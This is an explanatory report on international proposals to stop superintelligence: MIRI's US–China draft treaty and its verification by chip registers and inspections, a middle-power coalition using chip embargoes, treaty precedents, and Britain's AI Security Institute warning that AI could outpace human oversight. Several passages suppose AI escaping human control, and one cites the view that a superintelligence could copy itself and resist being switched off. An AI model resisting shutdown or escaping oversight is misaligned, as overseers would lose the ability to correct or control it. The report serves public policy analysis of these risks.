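| Build capacity | Recruit specialists and fund safety research | Partly taken: Britain, for example, funds research on control |
| | Fund trial verification projects | Mostly left to nonprofit researchers |
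| | Regulate AI agents | Not taken in the US, where a pending bill offers voluntary guidelines |
| Act at home | Share confidential information between AI companies and officials | Partly taken: a voluntary US process since June 2026 |
| | Create a government team to assess models | Partly taken: CAISI, which is older than MIRI's report |
| | Run AI strategy from the White House | Partly taken: Trump named a head for his "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026 |

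On 25 September, Axios reported the announcement of the hotline, a channel for AI incidents. Nvidia's software is a limited result. Reuters reported in December 2025 that it could show which country a chip was operating in, but that customers would choose whether to install it. Scher and colleagues had already warned that owners could refuse such updates and that a government could probably defeat them.

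Governments have mostly taken the steps that give them information, and none of the steps taken would stop a company from training a model. Governments also had other reasons for several of these steps. The United States introduced its chip controls in 2022 to limit China's military and technological progress, and Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its more advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

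MIRI does some of the verification research itself. In 2026 it published work on detecting training secretly spread across many sites, and on slowing the connections between chips so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot easily train a large model.

The report then sketches six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the first, the two leaders promise never to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. This would extend Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In the second, the countries confidentially tell each other every year what their most consequential AI systems can do and where their data centres are, and give notice before large training runs. The September channel belongs to this stage. In the third, they negotiate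 limits on training and rehearse inspections, and in the fourth they put the agreement into force. In the fifth, researchers work on alignment while governments deal with problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. In the sixth, the world safely builds superintelligence, the technology that the agreement bans.

The hardest step is from the second stage to the third. Rival governments often exchange information while continuing to compete, because they give up little by doing so. A limit on training would make both countries' leading companies stop their main work, and the first two stages would not necessarily make either government more willing to accept that.

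### What the team tells legislators

Members of both houses of Congress have asked MIRI which laws would help. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* distinguishes laws that could pass more easily today but would mainly be steps toward stronger ones from laws that would address the core of the problem but look much harder to pass. MIRI has much more to offer on the second kind, so it gives legislators a draft treaty. It adds that its staff are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes.

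In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to persuade major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. It said that nothing less would prevent disaster, while recognising that policymakers mostly work by compromise. It has nevertheless supported at least one intermediate step, the testing bill that Josh Hawley introduced with the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal.

In the United States the president negotiates treaties, so a treaty proposal doesn't give legislators an obvious bill to introduce. Congress could take several of the immediate steps itself, such as requiring a register of large chip clusters or paying for trial inspections. A register would be useful whatever limit a future treaty set, and legislators who doubt the extinction argument might still vote for it to stop chip smuggling.

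### Rivals as allies against a shared threat

The team also has to explain why two countries that distrust each other would cooperate for decades. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance between rivals facing a common enemy, and gives seven examples of such alliances. The dates in the table are MIRI's, and the last column adds what happened next.

| Coalition | Rivals who fought on the same side | What followed |
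|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League against Persia, 481–479 BC | Athens and Sparta | War between them within about 20 years |
| Holy League against the Ottomans, 1571–73 | Venice and Spain | Venice made a separate peace in 1573 |
| Crimean War alliance against Russia, 1854–56 | Britain and France | Victory, and peace between them |
| Allies in the First World War, 1914–18 | Russia and Japan | Russia made a separate peace in 1918 |
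| Allies in the Second World War, 1939–45 | The Soviet Union and the Western powers | The Cold War |
| Second United Front against Japan, 1936–46 | Chinese Nationalists and Communists | They resumed their civil war |
| Campaign against Islamic State, 2014–19 | The United States and Iran; Turkey and Kurdish forces | Turkey attacked the Kurdish forces in 2019 |

The examples show that hatred and ideology do not always prevent cooperation. MIRI adds that countries will bear enormous costs when they feel threatened. The United States spent more than 40% of its GDP on the Second World War at the peak, and MIRI expects halting AI to cost far less.

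MIRI prefers this comparison to the usual one with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them and tried to stop the weapons from spreading. The proposed agreement would prevent everyone, including the superpowers and their companies, from creating superintelligence. MIRI also sees non-proliferation as preserving the existing order, whereas members of a wartime coalition plan for what comes next. The Allies designed the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944, before they had won. Members of the AI coalition would use the halt to solve the problems that made it necessary.

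The Second World War is a less encouraging precedent for acting early. The Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Hitler until Germany invaded it in June 1941, and the United States entered the war after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor. Members of an AI coalition would have to act before superintelligent AI existed, based on a prediction that many experts dispute. The Crimean War is a better precedent, because Britain and France fought to stop Russia from becoming too powerful, though Russia had attacked neither of them.

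By MIRI's dates, none of the seven coalitions lasted more than ten years, but the halt it proposes might have to last for decades. MIRI accepts that critics could say the threat from AI is not clear, external or possible to defeat, and replies that the threat will become clearer with time. It imagines one superpower becoming fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone while the other is doubtful enough to hesitate. The more doubtful superpower would be more likely to leave the agreement if the danger seemed to fade.

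### When some countries stay outside

MIRI discusses in detail the objection that, if only some countries join its proposed agreement, the most careful ones would slow down while the reckless continue. Researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and companies there could undercut those that follow its rules. A member could hide forbidden work in a non-member country. Small countries might refuse to join because intelligence gathering and inspections would cost them a lot relative to their economies.

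MIRI's plan for restraining countries outside the agreement relies on controlling chips. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would include nearly every company needed to make advanced chips, so outsiders could not replace their chips as they wore out or became obsolete. Members would also control remote access to their data centres, which would keep outsiders from renting the computing power they could not buy.

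The coalition would then use incentives and penalties to get other countries to join. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Countries that refused could lose access to chips and raw materials, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Former AI developers could get funded jobs in safer research, which would make it more expensive for another country to hire them.

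MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as evidence that the world can deal with countries that refuse to cooperate, but the record is mixed. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Sabotage, sanctions and air strikes slowed Iran's nuclear programme but led to repeated confrontation.

MIRI wants at least as much participation as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, but by its own argument the agreement would need to work much better. The world has survived several countries acquiring nuclear weapons outside that treaty, but MIRI argues that a single reckless superintelligence project could cancel out the caution of every other country.

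The chip argument partly addresses this, because North Korea could make its own plutonium but not its own advanced processors. The coalition would also have an advantage over a country that began without a stockpile. But a country that already owned many chips would be harder to stop, so MIRI says that every such country must join. Small countries can safely stay outside, but the agreement is still less flexible than partial adoption suggests.

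### The Biological Weapons Convention

Scher cites the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that governments can ban a dangerous kind of research, but it is also the clearest example of a superpower breaking such a ban.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union, and ordered the destruction of American stocks. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and other countries signed a treaty that forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty took effect in 1975, but it created no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

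The Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

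Nixon's unilateral renunciation of biological weapons quickly led to a treaty, which offers some encouragement to campaigners for national laws. But he gave up very little, because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. Neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks advanced AI has little military value.

MIRI's draft would avoid the most obvious mistake of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, by providing for inspectors, chip registers and short-notice visits. Inspectors would find a large data centre much more easily than a laboratory. The draft's research ban would be harder to verify, because a forbidden experiment on algorithms might need only a small team, which could work for a company with a lawful business, as Biopreparat's scientists did in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher and colleagues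 count on whistleblowers, but the decisive Soviet whistleblower came forward about 15 years after the programme expanded.

The draft may also repeat the problem of the Soviet veto. The Executive Council would judge alleged violations by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The other country could still act alone under Article XII, but using force against a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent.

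### Distrust and secret projects

Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Scher fears the same pattern with AI, where each government might expect the other to hide some chips and so hide a few of its own, along with a group of its best scientists. A government with a year's notice of inspections could build a secret data centre before they began.

Scher and colleagues therefore reject voluntary registration and would let both countries rely on their own intelligence services. They also describe stronger guarantees, which they left out of the draft. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips, or both could use processors that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These measures would make withdrawing from the agreement pointless, but military planners would be unlikely to welcome a foreign-controlled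 off switch in their country's data centres.

Intense competition also leaves little goodwill for an agreement. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a growing contest over the abilities of AI models, their adoption in other countries and the rules that spread with them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends including more technical experts in unofficial talks between the two countries. If collaboration proves impossible, it suggests that the United States work with Britain and Japan. Working with them might produce useful standards, but MIRI's plan would still need China.

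Scher and colleagues expect the biggest sites to be found on the first day. Inspectors would register clusters of 1,000 chips by about the tenth day and clusters of 100 by about the hundredth. The smallest clusters covered by the agreement might take until the second year. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so official sales records would miss many chips.

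A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would use no more electricity than a modest factory and would exceed the training limit in about 12 days. This would break the agreement but would not necessarily be dangerous, since dozens of existing models passed that limit long ago. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which is closer to the scale of recent frontier models. The threat from secret projects of this size would therefore grow slowly, as long as training methods stay the same.

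Research is harder to check. Scher estimates that the leading AI companies have roughly 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, or perhaps 100,000 people including hardware firms and others. Inspectors could interview them and work permanently inside the companies, much as two federal inspectors work at every American nuclear power plant. Scher calls these measures a "kitchen sink approach" and admits he is not sure they would work.

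### Leaked secrets and the cost to industry

Inspectors could also learn what makes a company's models better than its rivals', because developers would have to give them the code and data for any training run that needed approval. The inspectors would examine the data under supervision inside the developer's secure building. The agreement's technical body would keep its test results secret by default, and no country would get access to another's models.

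These protections would protect files better than ideas. An inspector would need to understand a company's methods to decide whether it had used a banned algorithm, and could not be made to forget them afterwards. American developers would have more to lose from leaks because they are ahead. Scher and colleagues list leaks among their plan's drawbacks and accept that it would also give up America's technological lead, which may be the hardest concession for an American president to defend.

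They acknowledge that industry and financial markets would bear costs but do not estimate them. Scher compares AI with CFCs, which had annual sales of around $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out. He sets this against Nvidia's stock market value of about $4 trillion, although annual sales and company value measure different things. The gap is still wide when only sales are compared. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026.

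Companies could keep selling their existing AI services, and governments might buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips into monitored buildings. But investors have paid for data centres on the expectation that models will keep improving. A halt would remove much of the growth they expected, and the companies would lobby against it.

### Training that needs less compute

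If training becomes three times more efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then about four years into the agreement a run small enough to need no approval could produce as capable a model as the largest legal run could at the start.

The assumed rate of progress may be far too low. In December 2025, a month after the draft appeared, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model might fall by a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, the same gap would close in a little over 13 months. The research ban should slow this progress, but it could not undo discoveries that companies had already made, and a single discovery can matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

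Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which limits on training do not cover. Scher and colleagues recognised this in 2025 but thought their proposed agreement would probably be sufficient if governments implemented it soon.

In the same year, Scher warned that inspectors' work would become much harder if AI did most AI research. They could no longer rely on watching a few thousand scientists and would have to find out whether anyone, anywhere, was running a capable model on research problems. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that this shift has begun, while the US and China are still arranging talks.

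## A coalition of middle powers without Washington or Beijing

While the United States and China arrange talks, other countries could try to stop superintelligence themselves. Middle powers are states with economic or diplomatic weight that are not AI superpowers, but there is no agreed list of them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers countries as different as Japan, India, France, Kenya and Peru. One proposal would unite middle powers in an alliance that punishes any state, including the superpowers, for racing towards superintelligence.

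### Why smaller states might want a ban

The case for the alliance starts from its members' self-interest. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead will grow until it can overpower everyone else. The race could end with one superpower dominating the world, a losing superpower attacking before the leader becomes too strong, or AI escaping human control. Middle powers would suffer in each case and could do little to influence which one happened.

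Many middle powers would probably back a superpower and hope it won, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The bet succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rival, and then respects its ally's sovereignty when nothing compels it to. Even if each of these independently had an 80% chance, the chance of all four would be only about 41%.

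The weakest premise is that the leader's advantage can only grow. Rivals can copy published methods and hire the leader's staff, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind the American ones. The argument also depends on AI becoming able to automate research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* offers no detailed forecast for what happens if progress stalls before then. In that case, the members of an alliance would have quarrelled with both superpowers to prevent a system that would not have been built anyway.

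A middle power acting alone has few good options. Some have nuclear weapons, but a government could hardly define in advance which AI research would justify a nuclear strike, and it could not start with a mild strike. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or the machines that make them, but the paper predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a few years.

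### How the agreement would work

The same researchers then designed an agreement for middle powers to sign together. For technical rules, it relies on a separate verification framework and suggests using Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, which contain the training limits and chip registers. It adds a way to push other countries into that framework without needing a superpower at the start.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Before then, governments could show one another that they were willing to join, without yet bearing the agreement's burdens or provoking anyone.

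The GDP condition is fairly easy to meet, since the European Union and Japan together produce a little over a fifth of world output. But they have only about 7% of the world's people, and adding Britain, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Taiwan would still leave the total under 10%. The coalition would therefore need India, or several countries as populous as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

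From the first day, members would accept the limits and inspections, stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of their AI services. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one precedent for these trade restrictions, because it bars its members from trading certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

Most of the AI used in middle powers comes from American companies, so a strict import rule would deprive members' hospitals, banks and software firms of tools that their foreign competitors could still use. Chemical companies lost far less under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because they could go on selling almost everything they made.

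If a state continued dangerous AI research outside the framework, members would impose tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. They would agree beforehand which research triggered which penalty, so the state would know what to expect. Because all members would act together, it could not easily single one out for retaliation. In extreme cases the agreement would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and allow members to use force in self-defence. MIRI's draft makes a similar legal claim, but there the two superpowers would normally enforce the agreement.

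The trade rules are meant to make the coalition grow. Each new member enlarges the protected market and makes it harder for countries to stay outside. At some point either superpower could badly damage the other by joining, because its rival would then face the rest of the world alone. That prospect might persuade both to join, but it could also lead one of them to break up the coalition while it was still small.

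Critics of the proposal point out that a government expecting superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The designers largely agree, which is why they included the right to use force. One of them said he would be surprised if the coalition formed quickly enough to avoid carrying out any of its threats. He hoped that severe economic measures would at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. The plan therefore relies on the threat of force as well as trade rules, and its prospects worsen every year that governments wait.

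### What the chip-making states could withhold

The coalition's best source of pressure is the supply chain for AI chips. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and up to 500 specialised chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Four middle powers control parts of the process that are very hard to replace.

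| State | What it supplies | Where buyers could turn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips | Nowhere yet |
| Japan | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make about half of the world's silicon wafers; Japanese firms dominate photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing | A few smaller suppliers, mainly in Germany, the United States and Taiwan |
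| Taiwan | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors | TSMC's own factory in Arizona, Intel and Samsung |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make about four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | The American firm Micron, which makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan |

If the four governments stopped all of these sales to both superpowers, American companies would soon run short of new AI chips. TSMC's Arizona factory could not make up the difference. It is much smaller than the Taiwanese ones, and when it began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, the finished wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

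The embargo would not affect the chips that companies already own. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. That capacity has been growing roughly threefold a year, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training also becomes three times more efficient each year. Together, these trends multiply developers' effective computing power by about nine annually. Without new chips, it would only triple each year, growing 27-fold over three years instead of more than 700-fold. Progress would slow severely, but developers could still build models well beyond today's.

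The cost to the four sellers would depend on how much they withheld. TSMC said AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue of about $122 billion, so an embargo on those chips alone would have cost it a little over $20 billion that year, and it would cost more now. An embargo on everything TSMC sells would cost far more, because customers in North America provided about three-quarters of its revenue. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025.

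Washington could retaliate through the same supply chain. ASML's EUV machines need light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea run on equipment from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and a factory that lacks one essential type of machine cannot make advanced chips. China refines most of the world's rare earths and restricted exports of several in 2025. Military dependence on the United States is greater still. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

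Past embargoes on chipmaking suggest how long the pressure would last. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running and found other sources, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. Chinese firms have made fairly advanced chips with older machines, though in smaller numbers and at higher cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine and that the Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028.

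China has therefore already absorbed much of the harm the coalition could do to it. A new embargo would mostly hurt the United States, and American officials would see it as helping Beijing, whatever its purpose. An embargo therefore seems unlikely to put equal pressure on both superpowers to join, as its designers hope.

There is little sign that the four states would combine against Washington. *GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated the response to the American chip controls of 2022, with language models playing 13 governments, companies and groups of countries. The players formed 77 coalitions, none of which included members of both the American and Chinese sides. Taiwan, the countries that make chipmaking equipment and the other uncommitted players joined the Western bloc. The simulated Taiwan supported keeping the controls, because its security depends on others being unable to replace its factories.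 The simulation is weak evidence, since the models were imitating past behaviour in a dispute that had nothing to do with extinction, but real governments have behaved much the same way so far.

In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and an international institution to oversee them, but they did not ask for a ban. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists only one of the four chip states, the Netherlands, among the signatories. The 20 countries together have roughly 15% of the world's GDP and 6% of its population, so they would not meet either condition for the middle-power agreement even if all of them signed it.

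Taiwan also poses a legal problem, because few countries recognise it as a state and China objects when it joins treaties. The Montreal Protocol offers a way around this. Taiwan could not become a party, but it followed the rules anyway to avoid trade penalties.

The chip states might do better with a more modest goal. Scher and colleagues expect that the council governing their US–China agreement could later admit countries with particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands or South Korea could ask for a seat in return for cooperating with the agreement's chip controls, without having to embargo an ally. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes that supplier states withhold advanced chips, but from "compute havens" that attract AI companies with lax rules. The United States is one of the suppliers in that plan.

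### When Washington picks off one member

The coalition's promise to share the costs of retaliation would not stop a superpower from making one member a separate offer. Washington could offer the Dutch government a tariff exemption if ASML resumed deliveries, and threaten to stop sending parts to ASML if it did not. The other members would still share the Netherlands' losses, but the Netherlands could end its losses immediately by leaving the coalition.

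A critic raised this with the designers, who conceded that they had not had time to address it in the first version. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, and said the alliance would need leaders who sincerely fear superintelligence, including the prospect of permanent rule by an American or Chinese superpower, because members with shallower motives would be easy to draw away.

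The harsher the penalty for leaving, the fewer countries would join, because a government might later need to leave. The penalty would also have to outweigh anything Washington could do. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and its army protects several of the most likely members, while a new coalition might have only 20% of output and no army of its own. Only the reply about motives seems strong enough, and it makes the plan depend on first convincing a large part of the world's governments that the extinction argument is right.

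Recent disputes do not suggest that members would hold out for long. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes cheap chips for cars. China stopped exports from the company's Chinese factory, European carmakers warned that they would run out of parts, and within two months the Dutch government had suspended its order.

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law, lets it impose joint trade penalties when another country tries to coerce a member. In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. European governments discussed using the law, but Trump withdrew the threat before they did. A coalition that includes the EU would start with this tool, which is more than most alliances have, but nobody knows yet whether European governments would use it.

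### Models that anyone can download

Trade restrictions work on goods that cross a border or services that someone sells, and an open-weight model is neither.

If a Chinese company outside the coalition published a model close to superintelligence, members could punish China and order their own websites to stop hosting the file. But neither they nor China could recall the copies, so the penalties could only discourage the next release. To prevent the first release, members would have to announce a penalty for publishing such a model before anyone trained it. The agreement's red lines concern dangerous research and development, so members would need to add one for publication.

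A less capable open model would reduce what members gave up, since their businesses could run a downloaded Chinese model when the import rules cut them off from American ones. But it would also weaken the incentive to join, because countries outside the coalition could get good AI without access to members' computers. The chip embargo would be less effective too, because countries would need fewer new chips.

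The coalition would also have to deal with its own developers. The French company Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, including large ones. If France joined, Mistral could not train models above the limit in MIRI's draft, but it could still publish smaller ones, because the coalition's rules would follow the draft, which has no rules on publication. Anyone outside the coalition could then build on those models. A member could therefore give free research to a state racing to build superintelligence, even while an embargo barred the member from selling that state memory chips.

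Members could close the gap by requiring approval for publication as well as for training. They would be reluctant, because published models are their best hope of independence. The Paris Peace Forum points to Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that countries with less computing power can compete through better design. If France banned open weights, it would give up one of its few national successes in AI for a treaty that the two leading countries had not signed.

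### Three treaties that some powers refused to join

States have made ambitious treaties before without waiting for every country to join. The treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons went ahead without the most important military powers. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer included trade rules meant to draw in countries that stayed out.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Montreal Protocol |
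|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | September 1997 | July 2017 | September 1987 |
| In force | March 1999 | January 2021 | January 1989 |
| Condition for taking effect | 40 ratifications | 50 ratifications | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption |
| Parties | About 160 | More than 70 | 198, including every UN member |
| Main absentees | United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan | All nine nuclear-armed states and their close allies | None now; China until 1991 and India until 1992 |
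| Effect on absentees | Trade in mines almost ended; Russia still uses them on a huge scale | No state has given up a weapon | They joined |

The landmine ban is the best example of such a coalition moving quickly. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, invited other governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a treaty. By avoiding the UN's disarmament conference, where any country could block a decision, they met the deadline, and 122 states signed in December 1997. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea. The others refused, and the United States did not sign.

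American behaviour changed somewhat anyway. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991 and had stopped exporting them before the treaty existed, so the treaty explains only part of the change. In late 2024 it agreed to send them to Ukraine. The ban had little effect on Russia, which laid vast minefields in Ukraine after invading in 2022. Five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) then left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, was one of the two leaders who launched the September call on frontier AI. His country's withdrawal shows how quickly a state that willingly accepted a restriction can drop it when a dangerous neighbour ignores it, even for a weapon that cannot decide a war on its own.

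The nuclear weapons ban is a worse precedent. States without nuclear weapons negotiated it after the nuclear powers had failed for decades to disarm, and 122 voted in favour. The Netherlands, a NATO member that relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, joined the talks under pressure from its parliament and cast the only vote against. The nuclear-armed states ignored the treaty and lost nothing by staying out, because it has no trade penalties and the states that signed it had little that the others needed.

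The Montreal Protocol combined trade penalties with payments. Members had to stop buying ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members a year after it took effect, and later stopped buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside would gradually lose its customers. In 1990 richer members also agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The middle-power agreement copies the trade penalties. If the coalition wanted India, whose population would supply most of what the second condition requires, it might have to copy the fund too.

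But the United States backed the protocol from the beginning. American companies were among the largest producers of CFCs, Washington pushed for strong limits, and the Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to none. The protocol could take effect only once countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so the main users were already members before the penalties began. If the middle-power agreement applied the same test to members' share of AI computing capacity, it could never take effect without the United States, because all countries other than the United States and China have about 10% of that capacity between them.

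The middle-power agreement would therefore have rules like the Montreal Protocol's but, like the nuclear ban treaty, would lack the superpowers as members. States in the chip supply chain could bring it closer to the Montreal Protocol, because they have something the superpowers need. Without them, it would resemble the nuclear ban, except that its members would also lose access to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is sceptical of controlling superintelligence through an international agency or monopoly, arguing that such schemes face the same obstacles that long frustrated plans for international control of atomic energy. It suggests that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do, and proposes starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums.

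### Access instead of prevention

Most of the advice that middle powers receive would have them spend money and political effort on joining the race that the agreement is meant to stop. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* recommends that they first secure guaranteed access to frontier models and then share the cost of building their own. In an interview, the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht estimates that a competitive allied programme would cost about $500 billion over four years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also recommends cooperation, to preserve a choice between American and Chinese technology.

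Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has published the most detailed plan for using leverage this way. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and wants US allies to avoid being left powerless. Forethought argues that because Washington needs the allies' help to stay ahead of China, they should supply it with chips and diplomatic support and demand equal access to American models in return. It also wants them to host data centres, invest in the AI companies and use AI so widely that cutting them off would hurt those companies. If America refuses, they should be prepared to sell chips to China.

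In the plan's later steps, allies would demand switches that could disable American data centres if Washington withdrew their access. They would also want superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush other countries. According to the plan, inspectors would struggle to check this design, and it might bind the United States only if the country permanently gave up control to a machine, which Americans might reasonably find insane.

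Access to advanced models has more immediate appeal than prevention because it brings benefits while the outcome is still uncertain. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates, which invested heavily in American data centres and gained advanced models in return, as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Access can still end without warning, as it did for foreign users of two Anthropic models in 2026. The Emirates' investment may secure better treatment, but its government also signed the September call, so it evidently does not regard access as enough.

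The two strategies overlap more than their advocates acknowledge. Both require middle powers to keep control of chips and chipmaking tools, and both might end with a threat to American data centres. Forethought lists demanding a pause among the possible uses of allies' leverage. The strategies differ over what to do in the meantime. An ally that hosts data centres and runs its hospitals on American AI would suffer much more from a later embargo.

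A middle course would use the size of members' markets as leverage. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to admit only AI products whose developers accept pre-release testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Their proposal resembles the import rule in the middle-power agreement, but a company could comply without stopping its research, and members could keep using its models. The proposal is much easier to adopt than the agreement, though it would not affect a system that a company never sold abroad.

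The choice between access and prevention depends mostly on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Forethought treats loss of control as one risk among several and plans for a world in which the United States is in charge. Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, thinks nobody would be in charge. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere but calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely. AI scientists have found no comparable reassurance. He also argues that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve and copy itself and resist being switched off. On this view, access to such a system would be worthless, and real sovereignty over AI would mean keeping people in control of it. He wants Britain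 to ban superintelligence at home and then gather other states behind a global prohibition, a gentler version of the coalition without the embargoes.

If Browne is right that no government could control a superintelligence, the nuclear ban is a misleading precedent, because the nuclear powers stayed out of it to keep weapons they could control. But governments do gain from AI that is almost as capable and that they can still control. Nobody knows where that AI ends and superintelligence begins, so each government can agree with Browne about the danger and still want to get a little closer to superintelligence than its rivals.

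## What governments have agreed to discuss and what they have refused

No leading government had backed a ban on superintelligence by early December 2026, but several had agreed to discuss how to keep AI under human control. Britain, which had rejected Alex Sobel's bill in September, made the most detailed proposal.

### Burnham's warning and the letter behind it

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Announcing the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also listed AI that undermines human control among the subjects AISI would study.

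AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, in December 2025, was fairly calm in tone. It found that safeguards seemed to be improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and the report made no policy recommendations.

AISI's tone had changed by the end of November 2026, when it wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. He read parts of the letter aloud on 30 November at his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other select committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the longest passages. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would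 go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. It believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

AISI was more definite about safety research. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's view that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is close to PauseAI's premise that nobody can yet show superintelligence to be safe. But in the passages quoted in the press, AISI does not mention extinction or recommend a halt, and a government could accept them all and respond only by funding more safety research.

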